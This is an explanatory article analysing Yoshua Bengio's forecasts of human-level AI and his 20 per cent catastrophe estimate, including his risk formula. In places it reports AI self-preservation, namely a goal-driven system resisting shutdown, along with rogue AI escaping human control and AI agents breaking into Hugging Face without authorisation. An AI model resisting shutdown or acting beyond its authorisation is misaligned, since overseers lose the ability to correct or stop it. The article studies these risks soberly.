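# Yoshua Bengio's estimates of when human-level AI will arrive and how likely catastrophe is

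## What Bengio believed before ChatGPT and what changed his mind

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples. In a 2023 profile, TIME traced modern language models to his 2003 work, which showed that a neural network could learn the patterns of language by predicting the next word. Rob Wiblin, interviewing him in 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced him as the most cited living scientist in any field. People quote his forecasts because of that standing and because he changed his mind in public. Until 2022 he treated dangerous AI as remote. In 2023 he began saying that human-level AI was probably 5 to 20 years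 away, and he put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent.

*Human-level AI*, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that is at least as good as humans at most cognitive tasks. Bengio defined it in nearly those words in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee. His June 2023 blog post *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* defines *superhuman AI*, or superintelligence, as AI that outperforms humans across a vast array of tasks. A *timeline* is an estimate of how long it will take to reach a stated level of AI.

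Bengio usually gives his timeline as a *confidence interval*, meaning a range of years that he believes contains the true date with a stated probability, such as 90 per cent. Statisticians use the term differently, for a range computed from data by a method that captures the true value at a known rate over repeated samples. Nobody has repeated samples of the arrival of human-level AI, so his interval expresses only his degree of belief.

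In the FAQ, *catastrophe* covers both the death of a large fraction of humanity and severe damage to democracy and human rights, so Bengio's numbers are not estimates of extinction alone. *P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe, and people often quote it without specifying the event, the period or the conditions. *Loss of control* means that AI systems pursue goals people did not choose, and people can no longer stop them. Bengio explained the mechanism to the senators. A system that is given a goal cannot reach it while switched off, so staying on becomes part of its plan, which puts it in conflict with anyone who tries to switch it off.

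### What he said at the time

Bengio was asked in a January 2016 interview, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016), whether the speed of AI progress should worry anyone. He said that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress" and that much more science remained to do. He rejected the idea that an AI could improve itself until nobody could control it, because machine learning systems learned slowly, from millions of examples, and got better only in very specialised ways. His test of language understanding was whether a machine could give a reasonable answer to any question about a paragraph it was shown, and he said the field was still far from that. ChatGPT came close to passing this test less than seven years later, which helps to explain why it affected him so strongly.

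Bengio told Knight that people should discuss the consequences of AI, though he worried more about misuse, such as military applications and manipulative advertising, than about computers taking over. David Krueger, then a doctoral student in his lab, had talked with him about AI risk several times. Krueger wrote in a comment on V_V's post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016), on the forum LessWrong, that Bengio "has moved on this issue" and that the interview was progress compared with what researchers had been saying a year before.

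Bengio would not commit to a date for AGI. When the host of Voices in AI's *A conversation with Yoshua Bengio* (2017) asked whether it would ever come, he said "Certainly." Asked when, he described a climber who cannot see whether a higher mountain stands behind the one he is on. He said AGI might arrive in about ten years if existing ideas plus incremental work were enough, but an unforeseen obstacle could leave the field stuck for a hundred. For *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) asked every AI researcher he interviewed for the date by which AGI would have at least a 50 per cent chance of existing. Bengio replied, "You won't be getting that from me," and would say only that it was "not going to happen in the next few years". He repeated the 2017 range in June 2019, telling Takahashi in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*, "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years."

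He was much less agnostic about danger. When Ford raised Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about runaway self-improvement, Bengio called such scenarios science fiction and incompatible with how researchers built AI, though he allowed that things might be different in a few decades. In October 2019 he told BBC News, in *Why Terminator*, that superintelligent systems were very far off and that there might be fundamental obstacles to building them.

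In The New York Times' *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About 'Killer Robots.'* (2019), Bengio dismissed the "Terminator scenario", in which a machine turns on its creator, as "ridiculous". He told the newspaper that machines have no egos and no wish for freedom, and that people who fear a revolt are projecting their own psychology into them. When Wiblin brought up the word "ridiculous" in 2026, Bengio gave a different explanation, saying he had been thinking of the time travel and the robots, neither of which resembled the actual risk. His 2019 reason is a fair reply to anyone who expects a resentful robot, but it doesn't answer the argument he made to the Senate in 2023, which requires no emotion in the machine, only a goal it couldn't achieve if it were switched off.

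### What he later remembered

After revising his estimate, Bengio described the old one several times, and the descriptions differ. In the June 2023 FAQ, he wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his horizon for superhuman AI from "20 to 100 years". In his Senate testimony in July, he put his earlier estimate for human-level AI at a few decades to a century, although the summary at the front of the same document has "decades or even centuries". In August, he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away". In a 2023 interview for The New Yorker Radio Hour, he said that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected something like ChatGPT in 10 or 20 years and human-level intelligence in maybe 50.

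Part of the difference between the versions is loose wording, since 50 years is within a range of 20 to 100 and close to its geometric midpoint of about 45. The versions conflict mainly over the upper end of the range, which affects how much he changed his mind. Going from 100 years to 20 is a fivefold cut, while going from 300 to 20 would be a fifteenfold cut.

His recollections also all put human-level or superhuman AI at least a couple of decades away, yet in 2017 and again in 2019 he said that ten years was possible. Judging by those statements, his view shifted less than he remembers. Most likely he had no worked-out estimate before 2023 (he told Ford that "we have no clue"), and the later ranges are attempts to put figures on a general sense that such AI was far off.

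### How the estimate moved

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, according to his August essay. He found corner cases where the output was incoherent and took them as a sign that the system was still far from *system 2* abilities, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning, as opposed to the fast intuition of system 1. His column *Yoshua Bengio*, published in the newsletter The Batch on 28 December 2022, supports this account. In it, he wrote that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap" between AI and people. He pointed out that humans learn a new video game from far less play than a neural network needs, can plan a route without considering numerous possibilities, and are good at telling causes from effects.

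Within a month or two of the release, though, ChatGPT increasingly impressed him. He came to think that the best systems had mostly mastered language and that, at some statistical threshold, they passed the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human in a text chat. He had not expected that. ChatGPT still made things up and contradicted itself, but it usually at least appeared to reason.

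In March 2023, days before GPT-4 came out, VentureBeat reported that Bengio had called ChatGPT a "very small step" scientifically and "mostly an engineering advance". The smallness of the step was part of what troubled him. He told the Senate that the method behind these systems was not revolutionary, and that the jump in capability from combining it with huge amounts of data and computing power had caught him off guard. If old ideas could achieve that much, AI might also reach human level without a conceptual breakthrough to warn that it was close.

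GPT-4 also contributed to Bengio's change of mind. He saw clear progress on system 2 abilities, which he had thought were missing, and he judged it likely that nothing fundamental had changed in the design apart from more computing power and longer training or more and better data. Both points are weak evidence, because he relied on his own impression of the progress and was inferring the design.

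In early 2023, Bengio and Hu argued in a post, *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, that further scaling was unlikely to cure the unreliability of language models. They attributed the problem to the architecture. In their view, a good reasoner needs both a compact model of how the world works and a powerful "inference machine" that searches for answers consistent with that model, but a language model combines the two in a single network. They proposed separating them so that the inference machine could train on an unlimited supply of questions put to the world model. It could then grow very large without merely memorising scarce real data.

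This research was the last thing that led Bengio to revise his estimates. By his account in August, he had been working for over two years on a way to train large networks that might bridge the system 2 gap. Scale had now narrowed the gap, and he thought his method might close the rest of it. He wrote that it then "started to dawn on me" that his old estimates needed to change radically. In the testimony, he compared his position with those of his fellow laureates. Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known, while LeCun and Bengio thought some aspects of reasoning were still missing. But Bengio added that his own work led him to believe a breakthrough on them could be close.

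That last consideration is hard for an outsider to assess. Few people were better placed than Bengio to judge how near the missing pieces were, but researchers also tend to overrate their own programmes. He did address the obvious objection, which he had once made himself. One question in the June FAQ, written in the voice of a sceptic, repeats the image of the mountain hidden behind the mountain and asks why this time should be different. "Very true," Bengio replied. A major obstacle might or might not lie ahead, he wrote, but billions of dollars were now going into the search for solutions, and researchers were already working on every open problem the sceptic had named. He still didn't know how many obstacles remained, but he no longer took that uncertainty as a reason to assume that human-level AI was far off.

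### From human-level to superhuman

Bengio took a further argument about what happens after AI reaches human level from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023. Digital computers calculate exactly, so many machines can run copies of the same network. Each copy can learn from different data and share what it learned by exchanging parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People have to share what they know through language, and Bengio puts speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, a person would have to talk nonstop for about 13,000 years to convey a trillion 16-bit parameters. So even a system that used only the principles of human intelligence would learn faster and from far more data than any human, and would become superhuman. Bengio added in his testimony that programs do not age and are easy to copy.

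Greater bandwidth amplifies a system's existing ability to learn but doesn't supply abilities it lacks. Bengio told the senators that ChatGPT had absorbed in a few months a quantity of text that would take tens of thousands of human lifetimes to read, yet he thought it still lacked parts of reasoning. If AI does gain those parts, the bandwidth argument implies that superhuman AI would come soon after human-level AI, which is probably why Bengio gave similar timelines for both in 2023.

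### "Hiding behind the belief"

A shorter timeline does not necessarily lead to alarm. According to the testimony, LeCun had shortened his to the same range, but he still disagreed with Bengio about the danger. Bengio's alarm grew over months. On 29 March 2023, he co-signed a call for AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explained that he would probably not have signed a year earlier. At that point he was mostly worried about misuse, disinformation and the concentration of power, and saw harmful autonomous systems as a longer-term risk. He then read more AI safety research and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In July he told the Senate that loss of control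 could emerge in as little as a few years.

He already knew the arguments. He had read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of superhuman AI, before its publication in 2019, and by his own account he understood it intellectually without taking in what it meant for his career. In the 2026 interview he said more bluntly that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that human-level AI was so distant that society would benefit long before the danger came. He was working to make AI smarter, he said, and "you want to feel good about your work." He thinks reason alone is weak against such a motive and that it takes another emotion to counter it, which for him was love of his children. In the August 2023 essay he also wrote at length about a grandchild, then 20 months old.

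Wiblin objected that this kind of explanation can be used against either side, since critics say that people who worry about AI have read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that the arguments have to be met one by one, and said that for a while he had hoped someone would produce an answer that reassured him. His psychology helps explain why he ignored the risk, but it is hardly relevant to whether his estimate of 5 to 20 years is right. His record supports the psychological explanation of why he ignored the risk. In 2017 and 2019 he said that human-level AI might be ten years away, which already gave him grounds for concern, yet he was telling interviewers that the danger was science fiction.

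## His estimates of when human-level AI may arrive, 2023 to 2026

Between June and December 2023, Bengio repeatedly gave a range of 5 to 20 years for human-level AI. Since then he has mostly discussed individual AI skills, discussed short timelines worth preparing for, or said he doesn't know. Judging whether his timeline has shortened therefore means comparing statements about different events, most of which he made without saying how confident he was.

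### The range of 2023

In the June FAQ, Bengio expected superhuman AI in 5 to 20 years and called this a 95 per cent confidence interval. In July he told the Senate that a plausible timeframe for human-level AI was "within a few years to a couple of decades", and gave no percentage. In the August essay he again gave a range of 5 to 20 years, but for human-level AI and with 90 per cent confidence. TIME spoke to him late that month for its profile and reported the same range for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks.

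Bengio thus gave the same range for three different levels of AI, but his percentages don't quite fit together. Superhuman AI cannot be more likely than human-level AI to arrive within 20 years, because AI has to reach human level first. Yet if the probability outside the range is split evenly between the two ends, his June figures imply a 2.5 per cent chance that superhuman AI takes more than 20 years, while his August figures imply a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI does. He may have grown less sure over the summer, but more likely he meant both percentages as "fairly confident" and the range as a general sense of when AI will overtake people.

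In a statement for a Senate forum on 6 December, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) defined AGI as generalist, autonomous systems that match or surpass people in most or all knowledge work. He put it a few years to a few decades away, whereas in July his upper limit had been a couple of decades. Improve the News, a site that collects public figures' claims, gives the same date to a remark by Bengio that his "personal timeline for losing control" was "five years at least, maybe 20". He had earlier given the same 5 to 20 years for human-level AI, although loss of control would presumably come later, since AI would have to match people before it could escape their control. "At least" also sets a firmer minimum than his July testimony, which allowed for loss of control in as little as a few years.

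Both Senate documents also attribute the estimate to Hinton and LeCun. TIME reported that Hinton and Bengio had separately arrived at 5 to 20 years, which supports the attribution to Hinton. Neither document cites a statement by LeCun, so the only evidence they give of his agreement is Bengio's word. The looser December wording, "a few years to a few decades", is also wide enough to cover people who disagree substantially, and Bengio may have chosen it for that reason.

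### What 5 to 20 years implies

Bengio never said which dates within the range he thought most likely. One way to estimate this is to assume a lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times, in which the logarithm of the number of years follows an ordinary bell curve. Doubling the wait and halving it then count as equal steps. If 5 per cent of the probability lies below the August range's lower limit of 5 years and 5 per cent lies above its upper limit of 20, the bell curve is centred halfway between log 5 and log 20. The median is therefore √(5 × 20), or 10 years, which gives even odds of human-level AI by August 2033.

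The median depends on the choice of curve. A bell curve over the years themselves, with the same 5 per cent at each end, has its median at 12.5 years, in early 2036. Any central date quoted for Bengio therefore depends on an assumption he didn't make.

The near end of the range is harder to reconcile with the summary of his Senate testimony, which has human-level AI "possibly within the next few years". The lognormal curve has a standard deviation of ln 2 ÷ 1.645, or about 0.42, because each end of a 90 per cent interval lies 1.645 standard deviations from the centre. It gives human-level AI about a 0.2 per cent chance, or roughly one in 500, of arriving within three years, and a 1.5 per cent chance within four. Even the bell curve over plain years gives only about 2 per cent for three years. These outcomes are possible, but a witness would not normally mention a one-in-500 chance in the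 opening paragraph of his testimony.

The two can be reconciled if "a few years to a couple of decades" is just 5 to 20 years in words, in which case "a few" means about five and the chance in question is about 5 per cent. Most of the remaining 10 per cent could also fall before the five-year mark. Bengio had a practical reason to stress the early case, too. He told the senators that a timeframe within five years was particularly worrying because scientists, regulators and international organisations would most likely need much longer than that to prepare. In the August essay he followed his range with the question "And what if it was, indeed, just a few years?" He appears to have held a range centred about a decade away while wanting governments to plan for the early end of it. His words support that reading better than they support any specific probability distribution.

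### From a range to "agnostic"

In July 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio used a stricter definition of human-level AI and no longer gave a range of dates. The AI had to be as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work. The 2023 definition covered only most cognitive tasks and did not mention experts. He recommended keeping an open mind about the date because advances could continue at the same rate or could stall, in which case AGI might take decades.

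He was more definite about the missing breakthrough, which he wrote would join the knowledge and language skills of GPT-4 to the planning ability of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. He also singled out skill at AI research as decisive for the pace of progress. An AI that matched the best human AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies without rest, and it might take the field from AGI to superintelligence within months. If so, the date when AI can do AI research matters more than the date when it can do everything.

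Research Money's *AI development is like speeding in a car on a twisty mountain road* reports that Bengio told a Montreal conference, probably that autumn, that human-level AI "could be a few years, it could be decades". In Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who's going to control that power?* he says, "If it's five years, we're not ready." He gave five years as a case to plan for and attached no probability to it.

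His next forecast, made at the World Summit AI conference in Montreal in spring 2025, was only about programming. He said that in five years AI "will be at human level for programming tasks", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of "catastrophic risks" of agentic AI at World Summit AI*.

In October 2025 he spoke to The Wall Street Journal about AI's risks, and other outlets reported his timeline differently. The Independent's *'Godfather of AI' warns again that it could lead to the end of humanity* said major risks could become inevitable within five to ten years unless outsiders check the companies' safety work. Fortune said major risks could start to appear in five to ten years. Both versions could come from the same remark, but neither gives a date for human-level AI. The Independent also quoted him as saying "we should be feeling the urgency in case it's just three years."

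At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, he again gave a range of outcomes. Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) summarised the range as running from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology hits limits nobody has seen yet. In a podcast interview that Pomeroy and Whiting (2026) place at the same meeting, the host asked when his safer kind of AI would be in general use. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he replied that truly dangerous capabilities might be years away, or a decade or two, and that he was "really agnostic". LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, was therefore considering what minimal pieces it could release quickly in case advances continued at their current rate.

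He also said on the podcast that AI is "jagged", very good at some things and poor at others, so there might never be a single moment when it overtakes people at everything. He would rather track the specific skills that someone, or the AI itself, could use against society. This view weakens the case for any single arrival date, including the one he gave in 2023. It also makes his narrow forecast about programming easier to check than anything he said about AGI.

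By autumn 2026, Bengio was describing recent cybersecurity incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control of AI (Bengio, 2026, *AI Is at a Turning Point*). In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In December 2023, he had estimated that loss of control was at least five years away. The July incident doesn't refute that estimate, since a preview falls short of actual loss of control, but it does show AI agents acting without authorisation on a serious scale less than three years later.

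### The estimates in calendar years

A range in years moves forward with the date on which someone gives it. Converting the estimates to calendar years removes that effect.

| Given in | Event | Range | Confidence | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years | 95% | 2028 to 2043 |
| July 2023 | Human-level AI | A few years to a couple of decades | None | Until about 2043 |
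| August 2023 | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years | 90% | 2028 to 2043 |
| December 2023 | AGI | A few years to a few decades | None | Too vague to convert |
| December 2023 | Loss of control | At least 5 years, maybe 20 | None | 2028 to 2043 |
| July 2024 | AGI | No range; could take decades | None | None |
| Spring 2025 | Human-level programming | 5 years | None | 2030 |
| October 2025 | Major risks | 5 to 10 years, in case 3 | None | 2030 to 2035, perhaps 2028 |
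| January 2026 | Most human tasks | 5 years, or slower | None | 2031 or later |
| January 2026 | Dangerous capabilities | Years, or a decade or two | None | Until about 2046 |

Between August 2023 and October 2025, the far end of Bengio's range moved eight years closer, from 2043 to 2035. The near end barely moved, going from 2028 to 2030, or staying at 2028 if one counts the three-year case. By October 2025, the August 2023 range would have been roughly three to 18 years away, so "in case it's just three years" matches the start of the old range. The middle barely moved either. The geometric midpoint of the newer five-to-ten-year range is about seven years, which from October 2025 leads to late 2032, less than a year before the 2033 median of the earlier curve.

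The shorter upper end of the October range is weak evidence that his timeline shortened. That range was for major risks, which could come before human-level AI, and it was reported in paraphrase. Three months later in Davos, he again said dangerous capabilities could take up to two decades to arrive, which would be after 2043.

If anything, Hinton's range moved a year later between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, TIME reported his estimate as 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043. In April 2025 he put superintelligence 4 to 19 years away, or 2029 to 2044. PPC Land reported this as a significant acceleration from his estimates of two years before, an easy mistake to make when converting "years away" to calendar dates.

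Events so far have done little to test Bengio's 2023 range. The lognormal curve gave human-level AI only about a 0.5% chance of arriving by December 2026, so its absence to date would be expected under both his range and a much longer timeline. His forecast about programming is easier to test because it specifies one skill and one date.

### The forecast about programming

Bengio based that forecast on a trend. According to BetaKit, he told the conference that the length of the tasks AI models can solve doubles every seven months. He was almost certainly relying on a matching figure that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had published shortly before. Task length here means how long the task takes a person. At that rate, it would double about eight and a half times in five years, growing roughly 380-fold. If AI models could do one-hour tasks at the start, they could do 380-hour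 tasks by the end, equivalent to more than nine working weeks.

The inference from there to "human level" is Bengio's own. A system might finish a two-month project and still write code that a good engineer would refuse to maintain, or fail at short tasks that depend on knowing a particular company's systems. Extrapolating eight doublings also assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. Even if AI reaches human level at programming by 2030, that will be weaker evidence about human-level AI in general, because programs are unusually easy to test automatically.

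### Dates he did not give

Several headlines credit Bengio with sharper predictions than he made. The headline of a Fortune article, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), continues "within 10 years". But the article gives five to ten years as the time until major risks start to appear. It mentions extinction separately, as an example of an outcome so bad that even a 1 per cent chance would be unacceptable.

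Fortune ran the story again on 12 May 2026 with the same quotations and estimate of five to ten years, but changed the date of LawZero's launch from "In June" to "Last year". Fortune noted that a version had appeared on 1 October 2025. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct within a decade*, also published in May, drew on the October interview too, as noted in its text. Readers who mistook either story for a new statement would have moved the far end of his range from 2035 to 2036 and believed that he had considered another seven months of progress and reached the same estimate.

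The podcast The Diary of a CEO titled its interview with Bengio "We have 2 years before everything changes", according to a summary by Podcasts Distilled. According to another summary, the two years are the time left to set up meaningful governance. This is a judgement about how long politicians have to act, so it can be true even if human-level AI is 15 years away. Business Today's headline about human-level AI in five years omits the slower path described in its own summary.

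The headline of RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (September 2026) presents as Bengio's own a warning that he attributed to companies and endorsed. He says "there's a reason that companies are saying" that AI is moving too fast and "that we're losing control". He added that people like him had expected this for a long time. He placed AI that no longer needs human beings to act in the physical world in the "longer-term", without giving a number of years.

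## The 20 per cent figure of 2023 and how it was reached

Bengio gave his figure for the probability of catastrophe to Background Briefing, an investigative programme of the Australian broadcaster ABC. On 14 July 2023, ABC's website quoted him as saying, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." ABC reported that he had combined several inputs, two of which it named. He put the chance of AI reaching human-level capabilities within a decade at 50 per cent, which matches the ten-year median implied by his timeline. He also thought it more than 50 per cent likely that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale.

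*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a longer version of the quotation. In it, Bengio says he had spent weeks asking people for arguments that would convince him not to worry, and that nobody had yet given him one.

The two inputs that ABC named don't produce 20 per cent by themselves. A 50 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives within the decade, multiplied by a greater than 50 per cent chance that AI or people then turn it against humanity, gives more than 25 per cent. At least one other factor must have lowered the result, but ABC gives no value for it. Suppose the missing factor is the chance that society's defences fail. For a total of 20 per cent, catastrophe has to follow in 40 per cent of the cases where human-level AI arrives within the decade. Defences must then fail about 80 per cent of the time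 if the technology is turned against humanity in just over half of those cases, or 40 per cent of the time if it is turned against humanity in all of them. Bengio would then have given society between a 20 and a 60 per cent chance of protecting itself.

### Four statements and a formula

He had published a calculation of this kind three weeks earlier. His FAQ of 24 June opens with a poll for AI and policy experts, which Bengio also invited everyone else to take. He thought it easier to judge a chain of well-defined events than to predict catastrophe directly, and he warned that the poll called for expertise in several fields besides AI. Each of its four statements assumes "no structural and relevant regulatory change in our society":

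- **A.** Within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B.** If A is true, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to achieve something catastrophic.
- **C.** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
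- **D.** Even if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defensive measures will protect people from catastrophe.

Writing PA, PB, PC and PD for the four probabilities, Bengio approximated the risk as:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

PB, PC and PD are each conditional on the earlier events in the chain having happened. The product (1 − PB) × (1 − PC) is the chance that nobody does either B or C, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that somebody does at least one of them. The last factor is the chance that defences fail.

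Bengio published no values for these probabilities, but illustrative ones show how the formula can reach his figure. If PA is 0.5, PB and PC are each 0.3, and PD is 0.2, the middle factor is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.8, or about 0.20. These values also match what ABC reported, since 0.51 is just "greater than 50 per cent". Many other values would fit too. For example, if PB and PC are both 0.5, the middle factor rises to 0.75, and a PD of about 0.47 again gives a risk of about 20 per cent.

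The claim that Bengio took his 20 per cent from the poll is an inference, supported by the timing and by the match between ABC's two inputs and the first two factors of the formula. His wording, "I got around, like, 20 per cent", also suggests that he was reporting the result of a calculation. However, ABC's first input concerns human-level AI, while statement A requires a superhuman system that a midsize company can afford, which should be less probable. He may have been speaking loosely, as he apparently did when he gave the same range of years for both levels of AI. He had also collected poll answers from AI researchers he consulted, and his 20 per cent may reflect their views as well as his own.

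### What the figure would be a probability of

If the 20 per cent did come from the poll, it assumes no relevant change to the world's regulations. Bengio was campaigning for such changes, so his overall probability could have been lower. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to single p(doom) numbers in a footnote, because one person may give a high number because they think the world cannot prevent catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. It prefers several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society. Bengio's poll supplies one of these, for the status quo, but people who quote only the 20 per cent leave out that condition.

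The ten-year limit applies only to statement A. The misuse and the catastrophe could come later, so the formula doesn't give the probability of catastrophe by 2033. It also excludes any case in which superhuman AI takes longer than ten years. The lognormal curve fitted earlier to Bengio's August range gives human-level AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving within about 17 years. Raising PA alone from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the illustrative result from 0.20 to about 0.37, so extending the limit from ten years to 17 could nearly double the figure without assuming that AI is any more dangerous.

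The formula omits some routes to catastrophe. In the same FAQ, Bengio argued that an AI need not beat people at everything to do enormous harm, and that one that had mastered language could manipulate or pay people to act for it. A government or a large laboratory could also build a superhuman system long before a midsize company could afford one. Neither case requires statement A to be true, so leaving them out makes the result too low.

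The middle factor also treats B and C as independent, which they probably aren't, because if malicious people can use superhuman AI, careless people probably can too. With PB and PC at 0.3, the chance of at least one is 0.51 if they are independent, but only 0.3 if they always happen together, which cuts the total from 0.20 to 0.12. If they never happened together, the total would be 0.24. Bengio called the formula approximate, and this error is small compared with the disagreement about the inputs.

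### Why he averages the products

Since nobody knows the four probabilities, Bengio recommended taking them from a distribution, such as experts' answers to a poll, and averaging the product. Averaging the probabilities before multiplying them can give a different result. Suppose one expert gives 0.9 to each of the formula's three factors (the AI arrives, someone misuses it and defences fail) and another gives 0.1 to each. Their products are 0.729 and 0.001, which average to 0.365. Averaging each factor first gives 0.5 three times, for a product of only 0.125.

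The gap arises because the expert who is pessimistic about one factor is pessimistic about all of them. Averaging each factor separately discards that pattern and produces a set of moderate estimates that neither expert holds. Averaging the factors first will instead overstate the risk if one expert thinks superhuman AI is near but easily controlled and the other thinks it is distant but deadly. For example, if one expert assigns 0.9 and 0.1 to two factors and the other assigns 0.1 and 0.9, each expert's product is 0.09, but the averaged factors multiply to 0.25.

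The same reasoning applies to one person undecided between two views, as Bengio may have been. If he averaged over several sets of answers, his 20 per cent need not come from any single set of values for the four probabilities, and the range of 20 to 60 per cent for society's defences would no longer follow. An average also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. In the example, 0.365 is about half of one expert's estimate and 365 times the other's.

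### Cutting access a thousandfold

In a parenthesis beside the formula, Bengio claimed that giving a thousandth as many people access to such AI would cut the risk nearly a thousandfold. A simple model shows when this holds. Suppose everyone with access has the same small chance of misusing the AI, through malice or carelessness, and that people act independently. The expected number of misusers, *m*, is that chance times the number of people with access. The probability of at least one misuser is then very close to 1 − e^(−*m*), and cutting access a thousandfold divides *m* by 1,000.

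| Expected misusers before the cut | Chance of at least one, before | Chance of at least one, after | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.001% | About 995-fold |
| 0.71 | 51% | 0.07% | About 715-fold |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.46% | About 215-fold |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 9.5% | About 10-fold |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | Almost none |

The row with 0.71 expected misusers corresponds to the illustrative inputs. The claim holds well there, with the total risk falling from 20 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. It still holds reasonably well when the chance of misuse is 99 per cent. It fails when there are so many potential misusers that even a thousandth of them would be enough to make misuse likely.

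Nobody has the numbers needed to tell which case applies. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users when Bengio wrote the FAQ. If a superhuman successor had as many and one in a million would misuse it, *m* would be 100, and the cut would reduce the risk only about tenfold. If one in 10,000 would misuse it, *m* would be 10,000, and the cut would barely reduce the risk. When Bengio explains why anyone would ask a computer to destroy humanity, he stresses how many people in history have done terrible things, which is a reason to expect a large *m*.

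The model also assumes that the people who keep access are no different from those who lose it. Bengio wanted those who keep it to be carefully chosen and trained, with a committee deciding what to ask of the AI in its first tests. These measures could reduce the risk by more than the cut in numbers alone. But if the remaining users were mostly companies racing one another, they might be more likely than the average user to build something misaligned.

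### Help from other AI systems

PD is the factor most open to dispute. Shortly before the poll appeared, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, summarised an earlier essay by Bengio on "rogue" AI in its newsletter. A reader commented that his argument skipped a step because it needed to show that a rogue superhuman AI would be catastrophic even for a humanity with superhuman or nearly superhuman AI on its side, which the humanity of 2023 did not have. In the reader's experience, this was the most common objection among sceptics who accept that AGI is possible.

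The reader also suggested ways to repair the argument. Perhaps nobody could build an AI trustworthy enough to serve as a defender. Attack might be easier than defence. If an AI with an IQ of 200 could destroy the world and only one with an IQ of 300 could prevent it, the attackers would have a long head start. Or most developers might hold back, out of caution or because the law required it, while at least one group did not. Another commenter added that a defender would have to be aligned and safe, while a rogue AI would not have those restrictions, and asked why anyone should expect the defender to stay ahead.

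Statement D in Bengio's poll counts only *existing* defensive measures, so anyone who answers it as written has to leave out AI defenders that people might build later. Including them could change the result substantially. With the other illustrative inputs unchanged, raising PD from 0.2 to 0.6 halves the risk to about 0.10, and raising it to 0.9 lowers it to less than 0.03.

In the FAQ, Bengio accepted much of the objection. He agreed that a large and varied set of safe AI systems of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one, and he proposed that an international organisation develop a safe superhuman AI partly for that purpose. But people would first have to learn how to make such systems safe, and he would not rely on the systems alone. He worried most that somebody would find an improved algorithm, train it with the huge amounts of data and computing power already in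 use, and get a system far more intelligent than any other. "There is always a first time for things like this," he wrote. Whoever controlled that system would be holding something like dynamite, and no comparable AI would exist to oppose it.

This answers the objection only if the jump is large. If several developers improve their systems gradually and remain close in capability, the leader's AI will face others almost as capable, and Bengio conceded that society has a chance to adapt when progress is slow enough. The leap-ahead scenario also differs from the one in his poll, where Statement A describes AI cheap enough for a midsize company and the danger comes from the number of people who can obtain it. When one developer leaps ahead, a handful of people control a single system, so access can hardly be restricted further. Safety then depends on how carefully they handle the system, which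 is why Bengio compared the procedures he wanted with those for nuclear material.

### How 20 per cent became 50

Lists of p(doom) figures put Bengio's number beside estimates of different outcomes. Two more people on the If Anyone Builds It page gave 20 per cent in 2023. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, meant the probability that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was estimating, off the top of her head, the chance that AI would kill her before 2100. Bengio's "catastrophic" probably covered more than deaths, as his definition in the FAQ did.

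Wikipedia's *P(doom)*, the best-known list of such estimates, wrongly listed Bengio at 50 per cent for a time. A copy whose latest reference dates from February 2025 has 20 per cent, and one with references up to June 2025 has 50 per cent, so an editor probably changed the figure that spring. The error was still there in a copy from early 2026, which put Bengio level with Christiano and well above Hinton's all-things-considered estimate of 10 to 20 per cent.

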